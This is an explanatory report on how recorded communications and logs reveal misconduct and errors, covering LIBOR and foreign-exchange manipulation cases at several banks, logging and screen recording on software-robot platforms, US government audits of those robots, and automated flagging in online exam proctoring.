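In the US, enforcement has slowed considerably since the SEC's leadership changed. AltsWire reports that its new chairman, Paul Atkins, described the earlier approach as "not the way a regulator should act". The SEC now plans to rewrite two of its rules. One requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or themselves) to keep communications relating to their "business as such". According to Sidley, the phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and nobody has defined it. The other covers the records of investment advisers. The SEC has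 labelled both changes "deregulatory", which suggests that firms will have to keep fewer messages. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, from the industry group SIFMA, asks for a clearer list of what to keep and for safe harbours, conditions under which a firm counts as having complied.

ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that both proposals were on the SEC's agenda for October. The change for advisers took longer. Corso's *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (2026) reports that, as of 30 November, the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose lighter duties for advisers.

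The CFTC's rules on swaps look more settled. Under US paperwork law, federal agencies need approval before requiring firms to keep records, and the approval lapses unless renewed. In June 2026 the CFTC asked to extend the approval for its rules on swap records (CFTC, 2026).

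## What bank recordings revealed in the LIBOR and foreign-exchange cases

Between 2012 and 2015, British and American regulators fined banks billions of dollars for manipulating, or trying to manipulate, interest-rate and foreign-exchange benchmarks, which are published rates used to calculate what the parties to other contracts owe. The regulators relied heavily on the banks' own emails, chat messages and recorded calls, and they quote words rather than screen images. Most of this material predates the EU's requirement to keep recordings, and some dates back to 2005. The banks had therefore held the evidence for years, so these cases are a good test of whether anyone was checking it.

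### How a trader could gain from a benchmark

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what it cost large banks to borrow from one another. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) on Barclays explains how it worked. Each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow just before 11 a.m., for periods from overnight to a year. Until February 2011 the panel for US dollars had 16 banks. Thomson Reuters calculated the rate by discarding the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaging the other eight. EURIBOR, the equivalent for the euro, used a larger panel and a similar method.

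The employees who made the submissions, called submitters, worked for the same banks as derivatives traders, whose contracts gained or lost value depending on the result. In March 2006 a Barclays trader asked for a very low three-month rate because contracts on about $80 billion depended on it. One basis point (0.01 percentage points) on $80 billion for three months is worth $2 million. If Barclays' submission stayed among the middle eight, cutting it by one basis point would lower the average by an eighth of a point, worth $250,000. The trader preferred a submission so low that Barclays would be "kicked out" of the average. This could also lower the average, because a low submission that would otherwise have been discarded would replace Barclays' submission. Any gain for the trader was an equal loss for the other parties to the contracts.

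The 4pm WM Reuters fix, the best-known foreign-exchange benchmark, was based on actual trades around that time in London. Clients often asked a bank in advance to buy or sell currency at whatever the fix turned out to be. Suppose a bank's clients order €200 million. The bank buys the euros beforehand at an average of $1.3500, and its buying helps push the fix up to $1.3510. It then sells to the clients at the higher rate and makes $200,000. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) on Citibank accepts that such trading can be legitimate, since the bank has to buy the euros somewhere and may lose money on them. It becomes manipulation when the bank trades in order to move the fix. Traders at different banks who know each other's client orders can do this together.

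### Barclays

The FSA found that at least 14 derivatives traders at Barclays asked submitters for rates that suited them between January 2005 and June 2009. It counted at least 257 requests: 173 for dollar LIBOR, 58 for EURIBOR and 26 for yen LIBOR. A message asking for a high rate on two days counted as two requests, so there were fewer messages than requests. Some traders were passing on requests from friends at other banks. The traders and submitters made little effort to hide the requests. One trader set calendar entries to remind himself to ask, and a submitter set one to remind himself to lower the three-month dollar rate the following Monday.

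From September 2007 to May 2009, Barclays also lowered its submissions to avoid bad press. During the financial crisis, the press treated a high submission as a sign that a bank was struggling to borrow. Senior managers worried about the coverage, and less senior managers told the submitters to lower the rates. In October 2008 a submitter said on a recorded call that his manager wanted a lower number to show that the bank was not in trouble.

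Routine monitoring found neither practice. Barclays had no controls specific to LIBOR or EURIBOR until December 2009, and the FSA wrote that there was "no formal monitoring of anomalous submissions until April 2010". A month later, the bank began spot-checking its submissions against its actual borrowing. It had not considered LIBOR submissions an area of significant risk.

A small amount of targeted checking would probably have found the requests. In February 2006, Barclays' dollar traders made requests on 16 of the 20 days when the bank submitted rates. A reviewer who read the submitters' email for one of those 20 days, chosen at random, would have had an 80% chance of finding a request. Reading two days' email would have raised the chance to 97%. Random checks across the whole bank would have been far less effective, because the few hundred requests made over four years were a tiny share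 of its messages. Risk-based sampling could have found them only if someone had listed the submitters as a risk.

The reviewer would also have had to recognise that a request was improper, and Barclays had given its staff no policy or training on such requests. In March 2006 a trader told a manager by email that "we influence our settings based on the fixings we all have", and the manager did nothing. Two years later, a different manager told a trader to get the submitter to keep the rate low. A compliance officer reading the same messages might have reacted differently, but that is far from certain.

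Barclays' compliance staff received three warnings that should have prompted them to check the records. In September 2007 a senior manager pointed out the conflict of interest between submitters and derivatives traders. Compliance considered separating the two groups, decided that this was unnecessary and asked the submitters no questions. Within two weeks, a trader told a submitter that his desk wanted a high LIBOR the next day. In December 2007 a submitter wrote that Barclays and the rest of the panel would be seen as "contributing patently false rates". Compliance contacted the FSA about other banks' submissions but did not say that Barclays' own were wrong. Nobody from Compliance discussed the matter with the submitter. The third warning came in autumn 2008, after another instruction to lower the rate.

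The FSA had reason to suspect Barclays as early as April 2008. The day after the *Wall Street Journal* questioned LIBOR's accuracy, a Barclays manager told the regulator on a call that the bank was "clean in principle" but had been part of a pack of banks that understated their rates. Barclays settled with the FSA more than four years later, in June 2012. The FSA fined it £59.5 million and praised its co-operation. According to the FSA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings*, the bank also paid $200 million to the CFTC and $160 million to the US Department of Justice.

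Software could have found some of the conduct without reading any messages. In February 2007 a trader asked for a high three-month EURIBOR submission. The number of banks submitting a higher rate than Barclays fell from 26 on the previous working day to one on the day of the request. A program that compared each bank with the rest of the panel could have flagged that change, and anyone with a licensed data service could see the submissions. But such a program would not have flagged the submission that followed the calendar reminder, which fell by only half a basis point, to exactly the level of the published rate. Only the messages show why it fell.

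In June 2010 Barclays told submitters to report any attempt to influence them and to use recorded lines when commenting on LIBOR to anyone outside their team. In April 2011 a trader at another bank asked a Barclays trader for a high EURIBOR submission. The Barclays trader replied positively, and neither his manager nor Compliance heard about it. The 2010 rules addressed submitters, and he was a derivatives trader.

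### UBS, RBS and Deutsche Bank

UBS settled next, paying £160 million to the FSA and $700 million to the CFTC in December 2012. RBS followed in February 2013, paying them £87.5 million and $325 million. The regulators' lists of these penalties don't show what either bank's monitoring had noticed. CFTC (2015) describes how a yen trader at Deutsche Bank, who also made the bank's submissions, helped a senior yen trader at UBS manipulate yen LIBOR. Messages between two banks can leave a copy in each archive, so an investigation of one bank can expose conduct at another that never checked its own archive.

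Deutsche Bank is the clearest case of a search that began because a regulator asked for it. According to the CFTC, the misconduct ran from at least 2005 to early 2011. In April 2010 the CFTC asked the bank to investigate its dollar submissions, but the misconduct continued. The bank made no meaningful improvement to its controls until mid-2011 and had no formal policy on conflicts of interest between traders and submitters until February 2013. The FCA said in *Deutsche Bank fined £227 million by Financial Conduct Authority* that the misconduct "went unchecked because of Deutsche Bank's inadequate systems and controls". The FCA counted at least 29 people involved, including managers.

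The archive captured only part of the traders' conduct. Traders often shouted their requests across the trading floor, and a reorganisation at the bank had seated derivatives traders next to submitters in London. A telephone recorder would miss those conversations unless someone nearby was on a call. Traders at Deutsche Bank also tried to move EURIBOR by bidding for or offering cash in the market. That activity appears in trading data but not necessarily in any message.

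Once Deutsche Bank had to search its records, it carried out what it called the largest investigation in its history (Deutsche Bank, 2015). It collected more than 150 million electronic documents and 850,000 audio files, and reviewed more than 21 million of the documents (about 14%) and 320,000 of the audio files (about 38%). These are much higher rates than any routine check achieves. If the audio files averaged five minutes, playing the reviewed ones once would have taken about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for 15 people. The bank raised its staff for this kind of search to 200 and increased spending on it by 600% from 2012.

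In April 2015 Deutsche Bank agreed to pay $2.175 billion to three American authorities and £226.8 million to the FCA. A British subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud in the United States.

### Lost and late recordings

The FCA fined Deutsche Bank partly for how it handled the investigation. The bank destroyed 482 tapes of telephone calls that the FCA had ordered it to preserve, which the FCA accepted was an error. The bank also gave inaccurate information about whether other records existed.

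Surviving recordings were hard to find. Deutsche Bank had inadequate systems for identifying and recording traders' calls and for tracing trading books to individual traders, and it took more than two years to produce all the audio that the FCA requested. A recording is of limited use if reviewers cannot tell who was speaking or which trades the speaker was responsible for. The bank also formally told the FCA that its LIBOR controls were adequate when it had none, and the person who drafted the statement knew it was false. Deutsche Bank acknowledged "defects and delays" in producing documents and audio, and said it was upgrading its systems to find relevant communications faster.

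Other banks have lost recordings too. *CFTC reaches $4.5 million settlement with bank over lost audio files*, a summary by the law firm Buckley, describes a bank that received a subpoena for traders' calls in 2017. Early the next year the bank said it had told staff to preserve the recordings, and the CFTC gave it more time to hand them over. In late 2018 the bank reported that a design flaw in its storage system had deleted them. According to the CFTC, the bank had known about the problem as early as 2014. A bank can meet a capture target without anyone opening a recording, so a fault like this can last for years until somebody asks for a particular call. A bank could find it much sooner by trying to play a few randomly chosen old calls each month.

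Short retention periods can lose as many recordings as a design flaw. The FSA's notice on Barclays quotes calls from September 2007, February 2008 and October 2008. A bank that kept calls only for the CFTC's one-year minimum would have erased all three before the CFTC wrote to Deutsche Bank in April 2010.

### Foreign exchange

The foreign-exchange cases followed the LIBOR cases, but the FCA's notices on Citibank and the other banks cover January 2008 to October 2013, a period that includes the first LIBOR fines. Traders in London's spot market, where currencies are exchanged at the current rate, tried to manipulate the 4pm fix and a similar rate published by the European Central Bank. They also tried to trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to buy or sell once the price reaches a certain level, and shared clients' confidential information with other banks.

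Chat rooms gave traders at rival banks an easy way to do this. Traders used them widely at Citibank until January 2013 and at RBS until August 2012. Chat rooms were not forbidden, and the Bank of England learned during the period that traders used them to discuss their orders before the fix. The FCA does not consider such discussions improper in every case, because banks with opposite orders can reduce their risk by trading with each other. A reviewer reading a chat about the size of a client order would therefore have had to work out what the traders meant to do with the information.

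The FCA wrote in its notice on Citibank, and again in its *Final Notice* (2014) on RBS, that "misconduct went undetected for a number of years". Both banks relied mainly on the trading business to police itself, with compliance, risk and audit staff as later lines of defence. Some of the managers responsible for that business knew about the misconduct and at times took part in it. The FCA also found that each bank's control and risk staff did not effectively challenge how the business managed these risks.

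As at Barclays, warnings reached the banks by other routes. RBS received complaints from clients in October 2010 and January 2012, and in November 2011 one of its own traders asked whether it was wrong to share information with other firms. Citibank learned in August 2011 that one of its traders outside London had passed on confidential client information in a chat room. Monitoring may have caught that case, but the misconduct in London continued. RBS itself later reported the matter to the FCA, which credited the bank with acting promptly but did not attribute the discovery to routine surveillance.

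| Case | Period covered | An early warning | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, LIBOR and EURIBOR | Requests from January 2005 to June 2009 | September 2007: a senior manager points out a conflict of interest | June 2012: £59.5 million and $360 million |
| Deutsche Bank, LIBOR and EURIBOR | 2005 to early 2011 | April 2010: the CFTC asks the bank to investigate | April 2015: £226.8 million and $2.175 billion |
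| RBS, foreign exchange | January 2008 to October 2013 | October 2010: a client complains | November 2014: £217 million and $290 million |
| Citibank, foreign exchange | January 2008 to October 2013 | August 2011: the bank learns of a leak in a chat room | November 2014: £225.6 million, $310 million from the CFTC, and a share of the bank regulator's $700 million |

In each of these cases, at least three years passed between the warning and the penalty. The authorities spent some of that time searching records and negotiating settlements, so they were unaware of the misconduct for less than the full period.

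Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan, RBS and UBS settled foreign-exchange cases in November 2014. Together they paid the FCA £1.1 billion and the CFTC more than $1.4 billion. The US national bank regulator imposed a total of another $700 million on Citibank and JPMorgan, and the Swiss regulator took CHF 134 million from UBS. The FCA complained that, despite its well-publicised action over LIBOR, the banks had not dealt with the "root causes" of the failings in their currency business. RBS and UBS had already paid penalties over LIBOR. Barclays, which settled later, paid the FCA £284 million over foreign exchange, the largest fine the regulator or its predecessor had ever imposed.

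After the LIBOR cases, the banks focused their monitoring on LIBOR. Citibank improved its procedures for submitting benchmark rates after reading the notices on other firms, but the currency fix was calculated from trades and had no submitters. Its currency traders had a similar conflict of interest and similar ways of talking to their rivals, and the improvements did not adequately address either. Recording would have helped only if the bank had considered where else the same misconduct might be happening and searched those messages too.

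### Whether the messages proved a crime

The messages left little doubt that traders had asked for favourable rates. It was harder to show that the requests changed the submissions, and harder still to show that a submission was dishonest.

The FSA tested the effect of the requests by comparing them with what Barclays submitted. Of 111 requests for dollar LIBOR, about 70% matched the submission, 14% did not and 16% were unclear. Of 42 requests for EURIBOR, 86% matched. Some matches would have happened anyway, because rates move for other reasons. To reduce this problem, the FSA also checked whether Barclays' submissions had moved relative to those of the other banks, since a market-wide change would move them all. Many submitters also replied that they would help. But in interviews, one submitter denied taking the requests into account, and another thought he could justify the submissions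 from market data.

Whether individual traders had broken the law depended on what the submitter believed. In January 2022 a US appeal court reversed the fraud convictions of two former traders, Connolly and Black, in a LIBOR case. In Britain, Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, was sentenced in 2015 to 14 years for conspiracy to defraud, later reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, was sentenced to four years in 2019. According to the UK Supreme Court, Hayes and Palombo argued that the American judges had read the definition of LIBOR differently from the English courts. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent both cases back to the Court of Appeal in 2023, and that court upheld the convictions.

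In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions of Hayes and Palombo. The court reasoned in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) that a LIBOR submission was an opinion. A bank could often borrow at a range of rates, and the submitter had to choose one. The submission was false only if it did not represent what the submitter really thought. Hayes admitted trying to get submitters to choose figures within the range that suited his trading, but denied asking for figures they did not believe. The trial judge had told the jury that any submission influenced by trading advantage was automatically not genuine. The Supreme Court ruled that whether a submission was genuine was a question of fact for the jury, and that the judge had in effect taken Hayes' defence away from them.

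Suppose a submitter believes that the bank could borrow at any rate from 5.30% to 5.33%. If a trader asks for a low rate and the submitter chooses 5.30%, the trader has influenced the submission, but it is still honest. If the submitter chose 5.25% without believing that the bank could borrow at that rate, the submission would be false, even if the trader's message were identical.

Some messages come closer to showing what a submitter thought. In March 2006 a Barclays submitter wrote to a trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting". A jury might read that as an admission, or it might accept that both numbers were within the range and that "should" meant only the figure he would otherwise have picked. One submitter gave the FSA a similar explanation, saying he had moved his submissions by one or two basis points to oblige traders but thought Barclays could still have borrowed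 at those rates. The December 2007 email about "patently false rates" is harder to explain away, though it concerned pressure from managers, not traders' requests.

The Supreme Court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. His appeal did not concern the fines on the banks, which did not depend on a criminal conviction. The FSA fined Barclays for failing to observe proper standards of market conduct, for weak controls and for handling internal warnings without due care. A bank can fail on all three even if every figure it submitted was within an honest range. The FCA's foreign-exchange notices likewise penalised Citibank and RBS for weak controls. However, the FSA had reasoned that the definition of LIBOR did not allow a bank to consider a trader's position, and the Supreme Court has since ruled that doing so does not by itself make a submission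 dishonest.

The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecuted Hayes and Palombo, will not seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions* (2025). Hayes had already served five and a half years and was released in January 2021, according to the CCRC's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions*. The Serious Fraud Office's investigation produced nine convictions. *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded*, a December 2025 note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that five more of them may be unsafe.

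## Screenshots and execution logs of software robots

The LIBOR trials depended on what a submitter believed, which the banks' messages alone could not settle. A software robot has no beliefs, so a reviewer only needs to know what it did and whether the result was right. The robot can log each step as it runs.

A software robot might copy invoices from email into an accounting system. Each morning it opens a shared mailbox and adds every new invoice to a work queue, a list that tracks the progress of each item. It takes the first item, opens the attachment and reads the supplier's name, invoice number, date and amount. It types these into a form in the accounting system, clicks "Save", marks the item as successful and starts on the next one. Its instructions even specify where on the page to look for the amount.

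The Canadian government has a similar robot for invoices between departments, described in FMI's *Our RPA Journey* (2024), a set of slides from an institute for public-sector finance staff. When a request arrives by email, an employee checks the information and starts the robot. This check can catch a mistake in the request, but not one that the robot makes afterwards.

### What the platforms record

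Companies usually build such robots on a commercial platform, which also keeps the execution logs and has a setting for how detailed they are. On UiPath, one such platform, the default level is "Information". According to UiPath's *Log levels*, this level omits the values that each step receives and passes on, unless a developer adds them, to keep sensitive data out of the logs. The log of the invoice robot might therefore show that it finished an invoice but not the amount it typed. Two more detailed levels, "Verbose" and "Trace", include the values.

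Blue Prism, another platform, splits a robot into processes, which contain the business steps, and objects, which operate particular applications. Blue Prism's *Logging Best Practice* says that by default the software logs the steps of processes but not of objects. Customers can switch logging on or off for each step, or limit it to errors. For robots in regular use, Blue Prism recommends logging errors, decisions and when the robot takes a new item from the queue, but not the data that the steps handle. This is partly for legal reasons and partly because a robot that runs all day can fill the database, slow down other robots and block the archiving of old logs.

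Many customers also reduce logging over a robot's first weeks of use. Blue Prism gives the example of logging at 100% in the first week and 50% in the second. This suits faults that the developer built in, which are likely to appear early. It is less suited to faults that begin months later, such as when a supplier redesigns its invoices, because by then the robot logs very little.

ServiceNow's platform logs messages that the developer has written into the robot, if the customer has switched on tracking. ServiceNow's *View automation logs in RPA Hub* gives the example of an invoice robot that logs six messages, from the start of the run to "Invoice processed successfully", including messages about retrieving emails and updating the accounting system. The platform keeps only the latest 8,000 records and deletes older ones every five minutes. A robot that wrote six messages for each invoice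 would reach that limit after about 1,300 invoices, or sooner if other robots shared the log.

UiPath's video recording is off by default. When a customer turns it on, it keeps the last three minutes of a run. The customer can store videos of failed runs, of runs in which an item failed, or of all runs. UiPath recommends recording all runs only briefly, to look for odd behaviour, and then keeping just the failures. UiPath can also save screenshots when a run fails, by default one every half-second for the last 40 seconds, or about 80 images. Both features work only for unattended robots, which run without an employee at the computer.

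The Automation Anywhere platform records by default the runs that its control room starts. The customer chooses whether to store all the recordings or only those of failed runs. In an example from Automation Anywhere's *Record automation execution*, a set of runs took 36 minutes and used 12% of the processor on average without recording. Storing only failed runs raised this to 42 minutes and 43%, presumably because the computer has to capture every run in case it fails. Storing all runs raised it to 50 minutes and 82%. Recording may fail if the computer is locked or the window is minimised.

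| Platform | Text log | Screen recording | Kept for | Who can view it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath | Main events by default, without the values handled | Video off by default; last 3 minutes when on | Videos 14 days for failed runs, 7 for successful ones (business customers); screenshots 30 days | Accounts with permission to view recordings |
| Blue Prism | Steps of processes by default, not of objects | Its logging guide covers only text | Until the customer archives or deletes the log | Users of the control room or audit section |
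| Automation Anywhere | Audit logs | On by default; up to 5 minutes | Videos 7 days for failed runs, 3 for successful ones; audit logs 180 or 365 days, depending on region | Administrators for videos |
| ServiceNow | Messages written by the developer, if tracking is on | Its log documentation covers only text | Latest 8,000 records | Five roles, from business users to administrators |

### From an exception to a person

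Suppose the twelfth of the invoice robot's 40 invoices is for $14,000, and the company requires a person to approve anything above $10,000. The robot marks the item as failed, records "above limit" as the reason and starts on the thirteenth. This is a business exception, meaning that the software worked but a rule sends the item to a person. Retrying would give the same result, so developers normally program the robot to move on. An accounts clerk finds the invoice in a queue of exceptions and approves or rejects it.

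At the twenty-fifth invoice, the accounting system's window does not open. This is an application exception, a failure in a program the robot depends on. A second attempt may work, so the robot restarts the accounting system and tries again. After a third failure, it marks the invoice as failed and alerts the team that maintains the robot. A screenshot can save the team a lot of time, because the log may record only that a window was missing, while the image shows a message about an expired password covering the screen.

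The two types of exception need different people, because a clerk can't repair an accounting system that won't open and a robot developer has no authority to approve $14,000. If both types go into one queue, somebody has to sort them first, and a series of application exceptions with a single cause may make the business exceptions hard to find.

A well-built robot can also leave less evidence than a badly built one. Developers usually program robots to handle errors and carry on, so that one bad item doesn't stop the rest. According to *Media Recording Not Working*, a troubleshooting note on UiPath's user forum, the platform captures a recording only if the whole run ends in failure. In *Orchestrator Recording (Execution Media)*, a post on the same forum, a customer points out that handled application errors trigger no recording, so the customer's developers still have to program screenshots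 into each robot.

UiPath's newer option to record runs with failed items helps with this. It requires recent versions of the software and works only if the developer handles the queue with UiPath's own components. If a run pauses, for example until a manager approves an invoice, the video contains only what happened after the pause.

Retrying can also create new errors. If the accounting system saves an invoice but crashes before confirming it, the robot records a failure, tries again and enters the invoice a second time. The second attempt succeeds, so the item is marked successful in the queue. Developers can prevent this by having the robot search for the invoice number before it enters anything.

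### Errors that raise no exception

Suppose a supplier redesigns its invoices and prints the amount before tax where the total used to be. The robot reads $1,000 instead of $1,200, types it into the form and saves. The accounting system accepts $1,000 because it is a valid amount. The robot raises no exception because every window opened and no rule applied.

When a robot enters a wrong amount without raising an error, the log looks the same as it would if the amount were right. In UiPath, the robot sets each item's status to "Success" or "Failed", and "Success" means only that it reached the end of its steps without an error that its developer had provided for. A business exception is raised only if someone thought of the rule behind it. A developer who forgot about credit notes, in which a supplier returns money, may have built a robot that enters them as bills to pay.

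A video of the last three minutes is not much better. The 40 invoices take an hour, so the video covers only two of them. If the mistake is in one of those two, a reviewer would see the robot type $1,000 but would have to compare that figure with the invoice to spot the mistake. For the other 38, the reviewer would have only a log without amounts.

Robots also tend to repeat their errors more than clerks do. A robot that misreads one supplier's invoice will misread every invoice from that supplier until someone changes its instructions. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), an audit by the inspector general of the agency that manages US government buildings and purchasing, warns that a robot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone identified the problem.

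The agency, GSA, replied that its controls made this technically impossible, because a robot could not delete or overwrite data unless its developers had programmed it to. The auditors answered that they had described a general risk and had not claimed that it had happened. GSA may be right about deletion, but such controls would not stop the invoice robot from entering wrong amounts, because it was programmed and permitted to enter amounts.

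### Finding silent errors by other means

To find such errors, a company has to check the results rather than the steps. Accountants have long done this by reconciliation, comparing two records of the same transactions that should agree. The simplest version is a count. If 40 invoices arrived, the entries in the accounting system and the items in the exception queue should add up to 40.

Comparing totals finds more errors. Suppose the suppliers' figures for the day add up to $60,000, but the robot's entries come to $71,250. The difference of $11,250 is nine times $1,250, so a likely explanation is that the robot misplaced a decimal point and entered a $1,250 invoice as $12,500. The comparison works only if the two totals come from separate sources, such as the accounting system and the suppliers' monthly statements. If the robot calculates the expected total from the amounts it has read,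 both totals will contain the same mistake and will match.

Reviewers can also compare a sample of the entries with the original invoices. The table shows which errors each check could find, assuming any sample includes the affected invoice.

| Error | Count | Separate totals | Sampled entry compared with its invoice | Supplier complains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot skips an invoice | Yes | Yes | No, because there is no entry to sample | Probably |
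| Robot enters an invoice twice | Yes | Yes | Only if the checker looks for duplicates | Unlikely |
| Amount too low | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Amount too high | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Right amount, wrong supplier | No | No | Yes | Probably, from the supplier who was not paid |

Sampling from the mailbox instead of the accounting system would also reveal skipped invoices. Complaints are a poor substitute for either sample, because suppliers have much more reason to report underpayment than overpayment.

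Robots are easier to sample than people because they repeat their errors. As with calls, an error scattered at random over 2% of invoices takes 149 checks to find with 95% confidence. But if the 2% are all the invoices from one supplier, checking one invoice from each supplier is certain to find the error. A company with 50 suppliers would need only 50 checks, which it could repeat whenever the robot or the accounting system changed. These checks would miss errors with a different pattern, such as one that affects only invoices longer than a page.

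Most recordings would be gone by the time these checks found anything. UiPath deletes its business customers' videos of successful runs after seven days, and Automation Anywhere does so after three. A month-end reconciliation may come four weeks after the error, and a supplier who allows 30 days for payment will complain later still. Both companies keep videos of failed runs for at least twice as long, although somebody already knows about those errors. Keeping videos of successful runs for longer would help explain errors found later, but it would require more storage and retain more sensitive data.

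TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020) contains a rare published example of auditors comparing a robot's records with those of another system. The IRS used a robot to collect information from several websites about whether a company was fit to receive a government contract. TIGTA used company identification numbers to compare a year of the robot's usage data with 2,774 new contracts. It matched 1,096 contracts to a distinct use of the robot. It found no matching use for 792 and no clear one-to-one link for 826, and the other 60 had restricted identification numbers.

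TIGTA made the comparison to find out how often staff used the robot, and states that it did not test whether the robot's results were accurate. Nearly 30% of the contracts had an ambiguous link to the robot's data, because one company can hold several contracts and the company's number doesn't show which one is meant. An invoice robot should therefore log the supplier together with the invoice number. Blue Prism's advice allows this, since it permits case and customer numbers in logs but not personal information.

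### Who reads the logs

There is very little published evidence on how often people open the logs of successful runs. The best evidence comes from two US inspectors general, who examined whether agencies were following their own rules for monitoring robots.

GSA had 119 active robots in December 2022. Its policy required the employees who ran each robot to review its activity logs every week for errors in logic or processing. According to GSA OIG, the managers of the robot programme said these employees had never received access to the logs, so they could not have done the reviews. GSA also failed to do the required yearly reviews of its robots. It never built the automatic monitoring that should have alerted managers when a robot read, wrote or moved more data than authorised.

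Managers and staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA published a new version of the policy without any of the three. Weekly reviews would probably have taken a modest amount of staff time. At ten minutes each, 119 reviews a week come to about 1,030 hours a year, roughly half of one full-time job. GSA had claimed that its robots saved more than 240,000 hours a year. The inspector general found that figure unreliable, but even a tenth of it would be more than 20 times the hours needed for the reviews.

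The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had the opposite problem, because its robots saved so little time. HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) found that HUD reported 14 robots in use and 13,644 hours saved a year, but staff were using only seven, which saved about 1,015 hours. One of the seven saved 24 hours a year, and reviewing its logs for ten minutes a week would take almost nine hours a year, more than a third of what it saved.

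HUD's platform could store logs centrally, but HUD didn't use this feature, and neither its officials nor the contractor who ran the system knew that the logs weren't being stored. The technology office didn't monitor the robots' execution logs either, although its policy required this. As a result, it didn't know that other offices had stopped using two robots or that a third was doing real work in an environment meant only for testing. Even a brief monthly look at the logs could have shown that a robot had not run.

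HUD OIG also mentions a robot that reportedly produced inaccurate results. Its user told the auditors that the office might go back to doing the work by hand. The report does not explain what the errors were or how the user noticed them, but the auditors learned of the case from a user, at an agency that was not reading its logs.

Two agencies whose controls had failed do not represent all users of software robots. A bank whose robots post payments may check far more. UiPath includes video activity in its audit records, and an older version tracked each download of a recording. A company could use these records to measure how often it reviews successful runs, unless it keeps recordings only of failed ones.

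Both inspectors general recommended better monitoring. HUD's technology office did not dispute the findings, and GSA agreed with its auditors' recommendations but with only part of the finding. GSA has since corrected the problems with its savings figures, according to GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan*. Progress on security has been slower. The federal website that tracks such audits listed four of GSA OIG's seven recommendations as open, including the one to reassess how GSA monitors its robots.

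GSA's managers may have been right that weekly log reviews were a poor use of time, though the audit doesn't record their reasons in detail. A person who reads a log without amounts cannot find a wrong amount, however often they read it. The automatic monitoring that GSA never built suits software robots better, because their work varies much less than a person's or a computer-use agent's. If the invoice robot normally enters 30 to 50 invoices a day, averaging about $1,500, a simple program could alert the accounts team on a day with 200 invoices or an average of $9,000. The program would catch a misplaced decimal point on a large invoice within a day, but it would miss the supplier whose bills were $200 too low.

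## Automated flagging of recorded exam sessions

Universities and professional bodies use proctoring software to look for cheating in exams taken at home. The software records the exam, flags behaviour that might be cheating and sends a report to a person, who is supposed to watch the flagged moments and decide whether the candidate cheated. Unlike a software robot that types a wrong amount, candidates who cheat know that a camera is recording them and try to keep the evidence out of its view. Use of the software grew quickly when the COVID-19 pandemic closed exam halls. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, three large vendors (Proctorio, ProctorU and ExamSoft) together supervised at least 30 million tests during the pandemic.

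### From the webcam to the suspicion score

Proctorio is an extension for the Chrome browser. Before the exam, the candidate shows an identity card to the webcam and may have to sweep the camera around the room. During the exam, the program can record the webcam, microphone, screen and web browsing, and it can stop the candidate from opening anything else on the computer.

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues) describes how the program turns these recordings into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. Each type of event has a weight, which the teacher can change before, during or after the exam. By default, sounds, head and eye movements, a second face, leaving the room, pasting text and switching away from the exam page all carry the same weight, while keystrokes carry none. The program also compares each candidate with the group average, for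 example in how long they took, and counts large differences as "abnormalities". By default, a suspicion level up to 35 counts as low and a level of 60 or more as high.

A candidate's score therefore depends partly on how the other candidates behave. Someone who works out sums on paper should stand out more in a group that types everything than in one where everyone often looks down at the desk. Because teachers choose the weights, the same recording can also look suspicious in one course and normal in another.

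Most of the signals have harmless explanations. The table lists some that Bergmans and colleagues' reviewers, ProctorU (2021) and Higher Ed Dive mention.

| Signal | What it could mean | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the screen | Reading notes or a phone | Restlessness, working on paper |
| Sound in the room | Somebody giving answers | Street noise, a barking dog, reading the question aloud |
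| Talking to another person | Getting help | A small child asking for a drink |
| Unusual movements of the hands or face | Hiding something | Rubbing one's eyes |

Who reviews the report varies by institution. At the University of Washington, only the course's instructor can see the recording. HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht's *F.A.Q* describes reviewers who look afterwards at only the moments the software marked. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring* describes a further stage, in which the reviewer reports possible fraud and an examination board investigates and decides. Vendors stress that their programs make no decisions. Proctorio told US senators that its software "does not make any determinations" about whether a candidate broke the rules, so an honest candidate's protection depends on someone watching the recording.

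### How many flags people open

In May 2021 ProctorU announced that schools and testing bodies were reviewing only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged. The company immediately stopped selling recording and flagging without human supervisors, and planned to move existing customers to supervised exams by the 2021/22 academic year.

ProctorU also sells human supervision, so the finding favoured its more labour-intensive product. The announcement does not explain how the company counted reviews or which customers it included. Other versions of the figure measure different things. ProctorU's chief executive, Scott McFarland, wrote in Times Higher Education that institutions reviewed 11% of the sessions the company recorded. If that were literally true, and the software flagged one session in nine, teachers might have reviewed every flagged session. EFF quotes a third version, in which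 about 10% of teachers reviewed the video. The announcement's wording is the most specific, but its figure is still unaudited.

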